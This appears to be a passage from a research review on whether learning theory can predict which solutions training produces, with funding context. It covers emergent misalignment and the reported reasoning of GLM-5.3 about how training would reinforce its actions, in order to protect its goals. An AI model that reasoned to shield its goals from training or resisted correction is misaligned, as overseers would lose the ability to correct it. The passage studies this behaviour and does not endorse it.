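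The prediction was correct but easy to make. If training gives a model no credit for continuing repeated phrases, the model is unlikely to learn to do so, and anyone who knew what the circuit does could have picked the same tokens. Removing the repeated phrases also changed how the model responded to numbers and parts of words, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

### Choosing between two rules that fit the data

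The bracket task comes closer to the problem in alignment. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to say whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. They left out every wrongly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model could then fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. The nesting rule rejects the omitted strings and the counting rule accepts them, so testing a model on them shows which rule it has learned.

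Because SLT favours the lower LLC when losses are equal, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that raised the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change in the data gives each string a weight proportional to

χ(counting) − χ(nesting).

Measurements on 30 trained models picked out two types of string. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and these were hard for the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and mostly have more closing than opening brackets along the way. Wang and Murfet selected these as hard for the counting rule. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset:

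| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Most models follow one rule or the other, so the mean accuracy is roughly the share of models that learned nesting. That share fell from about 30% to zero with the first kind of string and rose to about 50% with the second.

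Both rules reject all the added strings. The CoinRun fix, by contrast, depended on examples where the two solutions disagree, and such examples may not exist for schemers. The bracket result shows that data can affect which of two solutions a model learns even when both give the right answer on every example.

The theory predicted the direction of both shifts, but it gave the right mechanism for only one. As expected, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting models and barely changed that of the counting models. The theory also predicted that the "almost equal" strings would raise the LLC of the counting models, but the LLC of every model fell, and it fell most for the nesting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes. A simpler explanation may be that the added strings made the nesting rule easier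 to learn, because a string with more closing than opening brackets partway through is easy to reject by checking the nesting. If so, an informed person could have guessed the effect without measuring any susceptibilities.

The original split between the rules is itself hard to explain on the Bayesian account. The leading terms of the free energy formula give a split of about 70 to 30 after 10,000 samples only if the two LLCs differ by less than 0.1. With a larger gap, nearly all the models would learn the same rule. The LLCs may be that close, or the random starting point and the order of the data may largely determine which rule a model learns.

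Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on models that had already learned each rule. To apply their method to scheming, developers would need a scheming model and an honest one to measure, or some substitute for them. The measurements also take a lot of computation, and Wang and Murfet say the link between the features they control and safety needs further study.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made another prediction in advance in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Its susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn this property more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained the model on different mixtures, it did learn the property faster from those with a higher proportion of sparse grids.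 This extends the method to a different kind of data, but the prediction was about how fast the model would learn, not which of several rival solutions it would learn.

### The LLC in larger models

All the SLT experiments so far used small networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated LLCs for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the LLC with how far they could compress each model by rounding its parameters to a limited set of values. A solution with a low LLC should tolerate coarse rounding, because many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. For a model with d parameters and a permitted rise in loss of ε, their argument gives the number of bits needed for each parameter as roughly

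(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

Models with higher estimated LLCs were harder to compress. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit excluded checkpoints outside that range. Both quantities also rise during training, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The formula assumes that ε, the allowed rise in loss, is very small, but the main comparison allowed a rise of 0.5.

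Urdshals and colleagues present the result mainly as a check on the method of estimating the LLC, since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. The result supports the view that the estimates reflect something real about complexity, but the researchers warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true values. The study also correlates two properties of already trained models, so it does not test whether a low LLC causes training to produce one solution rather than another.

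### Emergent misalignment

Researchers found a clear sign of an unexpected inductive bias in large language models by accident. When they fine-tuned models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow rule ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("behave badly"), and training often produced something closer to the broad one.

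In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. To get a model that gave bad advice in only one domain, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. The broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a given size of parameter change, and its loss rose less when they disturbed the parameters. It also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text, which suggests that the distinction it relies on had already become important in earlier training.

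These measurements make the preference concrete. Robustness to disturbance resembles a low LLC, and a solution that needs only a small change is easy to reach from the existing model. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues used the measurements to explain a known effect, not to predict a new one.

Changing the optimiser's settings may not improve broad alignment much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of 29 learning schedules, which set the size of training steps over time. None improved broad alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower, though the test covered only one model and one dataset.

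Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is less general than its name suggests. They compared the original model's internal representation of each test question with its average representation of the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model (14 to 32 billion parameters) and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

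A developer could measure these distances before fine-tuning, so they are useful for forecasting. But the reported correlation overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result from the network layer with the highest correlation. A language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6.

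Li and colleagues' experiments on format are stronger evidence, because they changed the data and observed the result. They rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every case, by 52.5% on average. They also dispute that all these models acquire the same internal "misalignment direction". In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical). The directions learned from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. The broad solution that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared with the narrow one may therefore be specific to advice data.

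None of these studies derives the effect from the parameter-function map or from SLT, but they suggest that the bias of fine-tuning depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

### Reasoning about training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the behaviour closest to scheming. In transcripts from standard tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would change future models. In some cases it reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had asked it to consider this, and the tests did not mention training.

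Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A schemer would need it in order to protect its goals from training. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect other goals.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and metagaming (reasoning about how a task is evaluated and what it rewards). OpenAI has also observed elaborate metagaming in its own models by the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities.

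No current theory predicts this reasoning the way Wang and Murfet predicted the shift in the bracket task. Applying the free energy formula would require the loss and LLC of a model that reasons this way and of one that doesn't, and nobody has estimated them. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model comes closest. It implies that training strengthens reasoning that leads to reward, which is consistent with the observation, but it doesn't predict which models will reason about their own training, or how often. Hubinger argued in 2022 that a model might learn about its training and act to protect a long-term goal, but he also didn't give conditions precise enough to test.

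The transcripts show that the ability can appear without prompting, but not whether it appeared before or after training settled the model's goals. Much of the dispute about counting arguments depends on that order. Højmark and Newman therefore want evaluators to look for such reasoning throughout training as well as in the finished model.

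## Is the theory tractable, and who has funded it?

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed the theoretical study of inductive biases among 21 areas of technical research for which it sought proposals by 15 April. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or more if it received enough good applications, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. This area was neither one of the eight it most wanted to support nor one of the three for which it had a high bar.

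### What the call asked for

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, warns that a topic's appeal can be "out of proportion to its tractability". The warning concerns two of the dagger areas, more transparent network designs and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and not inductive biases. Still, the funder gave theorists a reason to look elsewhere. It starred a neighbouring area, estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, and particularly wanted people with strong theoretical backgrounds to work on it. It also said that the list reflected what its evaluators knew about and was not an objective ranking.

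The entry on inductive biases covers why networks generalise well and when they fail to, how likely scheming is to arise naturally, and what internal structures training tends to produce. It describes earlier discussions of scheming, including those by Hubinger, Carlsmith, and Belrose and Pope, as lacking a strong theoretical basis. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to consider separately whether scheming could arise in pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), in post-training, or while a finished model works on a long task.

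One suggested project was to study how real deep learning departs from the idealised limits that theories such as SLT analyse. Another was to work out training's biases for a simple model of computation, such as circuits of logic gates, and then extend the result. A third was to look for counterparts of ideas like the speed prior in realistic descriptions of training.

The entry also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Explaining why networks work so well therefore requires identifying what is special about real-world data.

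To be eligible, theoretical work could not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and it had to be capable of applying to systems like language models. Researchers also had to check that real networks do not commonly violate their claims. These requirements are demanding. For example, a proposal that relied on the free energy formula would have needed evidence that the formula holds for large networks trained with SGD.

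### Would experiments be enough?

Machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how a network's structure determines its generalisation. To the extent that current models are aligned, developers aligned them by trial and error. Researchers fixed the CoinRun agent without a theory and found emergent misalignment by accident. A sceptic can reasonably expect experiments to remain a better investment than theory.

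Open Philanthropy largely agrees about today's language models, and prefers thorough experiments to mathematics wherever experiments can answer the question. It funds theory because answering some questions by experiment would require an exhaustive search over a model's possible inputs or outputs. As AI systems become more capable, that search becomes harder, and people may have more reason to distrust what the systems tell them.

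Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply to the sceptic by comparing AI to the steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people and governments in Britain and France investigated. They argue that safety then required a deeper theory, thermodynamics. Advanced AI may likewise push the world into conditions far from anything in its training data.

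The history supports the analogy less than this summary suggests. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025), who co-wrote the paper, describes a steamboat boiler explosion that killed ten people at Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. By Hoogland's account, the theory came 20 to 50 years later, so the first safety measures were practical. He compares them to guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities, which are the measures a sceptic about theory would recommend. Thermodynamics also mainly explains how much work an engine can get from heat, whereas whether a boiler bursts depends largely on the strength of its metal.

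In other respects, the case for theory is stronger for AI than it was for steam. A scheming model might behave differently when it is being tested, which a boiler doesn't do. Parliament could also learn from an explosion that killed ten people, while the failure of a very powerful AI system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Nuclear power, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention, is a better precedent because physicists understood chain reactions before they built the first reactor. However, alignment researchers don't have a theory that makes accurate predictions, as those physicists did.

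Cost is a more direct argument. Wang and Murfet could train 100 small models on each dataset and count how many learned each bracket rule. No developer can afford to train a frontier model 100 times to count how often it schemes, so any estimate has to combine results from smaller models with some idea of what changes with size. That idea could still be an empirical trend, like the scaling laws developers already use to predict the loss of larger models. However, as Hoogland points out, these trends are much less reliable for particular abilities, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more reliable for motives.

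### Are networks too complex to understand?

Another objection is that we may never understand in depth how data shapes structure and how structure shapes generalisation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for this view. If he is right, effort should go into guardrails on deployed systems and into policy.

They reply that researchers have already found rich structure in large language models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into parts people can often interpret. Larger models might even be easier to understand, if they converge on simpler structures that many models share. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seems less accessible than any other region of the universe, but that physics could still explain it. They concede, though, that safety may require a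 deeper understanding than researchers can reach.

The concession is fair, because neither example fits the problem well. Sparse autoencoders help people interpret a trained model, whereas a theory of inductive biases has to predict which model training will produce. Averages describe a star well because it has vast numbers of similar particles. They also describe some small networks, such as those that learn modular addition. But a language model stores many unrelated facts and skills, so a description of its average behaviour could easily omit the one motive that matters.

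Timaeus, the non-profit that Hoogland directs, has reported more encouraging evidence. Its staff had worried that measuring the LLC in large models would take too many samples to be practical. Timaeus (2025) found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, even in models with billions of parameters, and said this had removed its main concerns about tractability.

This shows that the measurements are practical to take, but not whether they explain enough. The estimates can also be consistent and still be wrong. Timaeus itself said that it had not yet shown that its techniques would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that better scientific understanding would make AI safer.

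Timaeus' later progress was uneven. It had planned to work on models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. It also hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. Its January 2026 advertisement, *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, describes work on language models of up to 20 billion parameters, at the lower end of the plan. The near-term application it mentions is steering reward models away from biases such as a preference for certain formats. That would be useful, but it is a long way from predicting whether a model will scheme.

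### Would theory arrive too late?

Open Philanthropy accepts that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques. It says this research might still yield them in time because AI systems might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society might deliberately slow their development, or AI assistants might do much of the research. AI progress had not slowed by late 2026, so the argument now depends mostly on AI assistants.

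AI systems have become better at mathematics, and in 2026 they solved several famous open problems. For example, Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The time human mathematicians would need to develop a theory is therefore no longer a good guide to how long it will take.

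But those problems had precise statements that mathematicians had agreed on for years, and in many cases a computer could check the proof. Few questions about inductive biases are like that. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), asks which choices of optimiser or network design most strongly bias training towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. Before an AI system could prove an answer, somebody would have to define deceptive behaviour mathematically, decide how to measure the bias, and find assumptions that real networks satisfy, since a theorem with the wrong assumptions would be useless even if it were correct. The free energy formula is already a theorem, and researchers still disagree about how far it applies to real training.

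Some questions in the agenda are closer to being stated exactly. One is whether mathematicians can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Another is whether some formal language for hypotheses favours simple ones and still lets an ideal learner compute its best plan in feasible time. AI systems might settle such questions quickly once someone has stated them exactly. They could also catch errors like the one in Skalse's polynomial example before those errors lead to a debate.

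Timaeus (2026) reports that AI assistants now produce theoretical calculations, run experiments and write code there, and that the main bottleneck has become checking and directing their work. The organisation compares this to supervising graduate students. In a 2026 announcement of a new research organisation he is helping to start, Hoogland argues that theory allows more of the research to be automated because it gives a better way to choose among research directions. He considers a proof worth a thousand experiments and even a "pseudo-proof" worth hundreds.

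Those numbers are rhetorical, and automation could also have the opposite effect. If AI agents make experiments much easier to run, researchers may be able to answer many questions without theory, which strengthens the first objection. Automation also speeds up the development of more capable AI, so theory has to gain more from it than AI development does. Researchers would also be relying on AI systems whose alignment they do not yet understand. A computer can verify that a proof follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether a definition of scheming captures what they are worried about. AI's success in mathematics has weakened the objection about time since 2025, but mainly for the parts of the subject that researchers can already state precisely.

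### Timaeus and the grants that can be traced

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. According to *Timaeus* (2025), a grant record from the foundation Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus in January 2025, totalling $1,557,000, for operating expenses. The grants equalled about 60% of the roughly $2.5 million Timaeus had for that year, when it had eight staff.

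The grants match the subject of the 2025 call, since Timaeus uses SLT to study how training data and network design determine generalisation. But they do not appear to have come from the call. They were awarded about three months before applications closed, and are recorded as general support with no mention of the call.

No public list of grants made under the call appears to exist, so it is unclear whether any of the $40 million went to work on inductive biases. Two sources give totals for the wider field, but neither gives an amount for theory. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a 2025 news report, estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page from a research training programme, puts the funder's technical AI safety team's grants in 2025 at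 more than $150 million. The two figures may cover different kinds of work.

Timaeus has grown quickly, partly on short-term grants. Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct its research, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. By April 2026, Timaeus had about 20 people, mostly in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, with funding from Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute and others. In January 2026, it was offering contracts that depended on grants of six months to a year, and it could not promise longer positions until it had confirmed further funding.

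Timaeus has two main programmes, finding structure inside networks and patterning, and both rely on susceptibilities. Timaeus and its collaborators have produced much of the experimental support for SLT, including the work of Carroll and colleagues and of Wang and Murfet. Its favourable view of the theory's prospects is therefore well informed but not independent.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. Learning theory was one of the subjects it wanted to fund.

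UK AISI notes in its agenda that developers control only a few settings, such as the optimiser, the size of training steps and the order of the data, which together determine how billions of parameters change during training. It asks whether a few large-scale quantities could describe those changes, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas. If researchers could forecast when a model was likely to develop scheming tendencies, they could intervene before it did harm and before the developer had paid for the rest of the training run.

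Other questions in the agenda follow closely from existing experiments. One is whether the LLC, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. Another is how much a model's generalisation depends on its random starting point, which might explain the split between the two rules in Wang and Murfet's bracket task. According to the agenda, understanding and steering inductive biases is also the most practical way to prevent deceptive generalisation, because frontier models are hard to interpret once deployed. This assumes that predicting what training will produce is easier than interpreting the trained model, which nobody has shown.

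In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 awards. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The awards average about £450,000. The projects span economics, cognitive science and other fields, so only part of the money supports work on inductive biases.

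Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have one of the most relevant projects. Current optimisers find good solutions, but researchers can't easily predict which solution an optimiser will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which treats training as the motion of a physical system whose energy stays constant. It is designed to follow a known probability distribution. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether researchers can use its predictability to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones".

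If researchers could train with an optimiser whose distribution they already knew, they would not have to prove that SGD resembles an idealised sampler, which is one of the main difficulties with existing theories. But they would still have to find out which parameter settings correspond to aligned models and how much probability those settings receive. The stated goal also assumes, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do, that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. And developers would have to adopt the new optimiser, which they are unlikely to do if it makes training much slower or the models worse.

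Another award went to Ben Van Roy of Stanford, who will formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. If he succeeds, the model could supply some of the precise problem statements that the field lacks. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the programme, describes two more awards. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto will use simulated particle physics data as a test bed, because theorists often rely on models of data that are too simple. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists correction, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.

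When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It has since written on its website (*The Alignment Project*) that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Some of the people behind the fund are founding the new organisation that Hoogland announced, together with researchers from Timaeus. They are members of AISI's alignment team and include its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to pursue both theoretical and experimental projects, all of which they say could fail.
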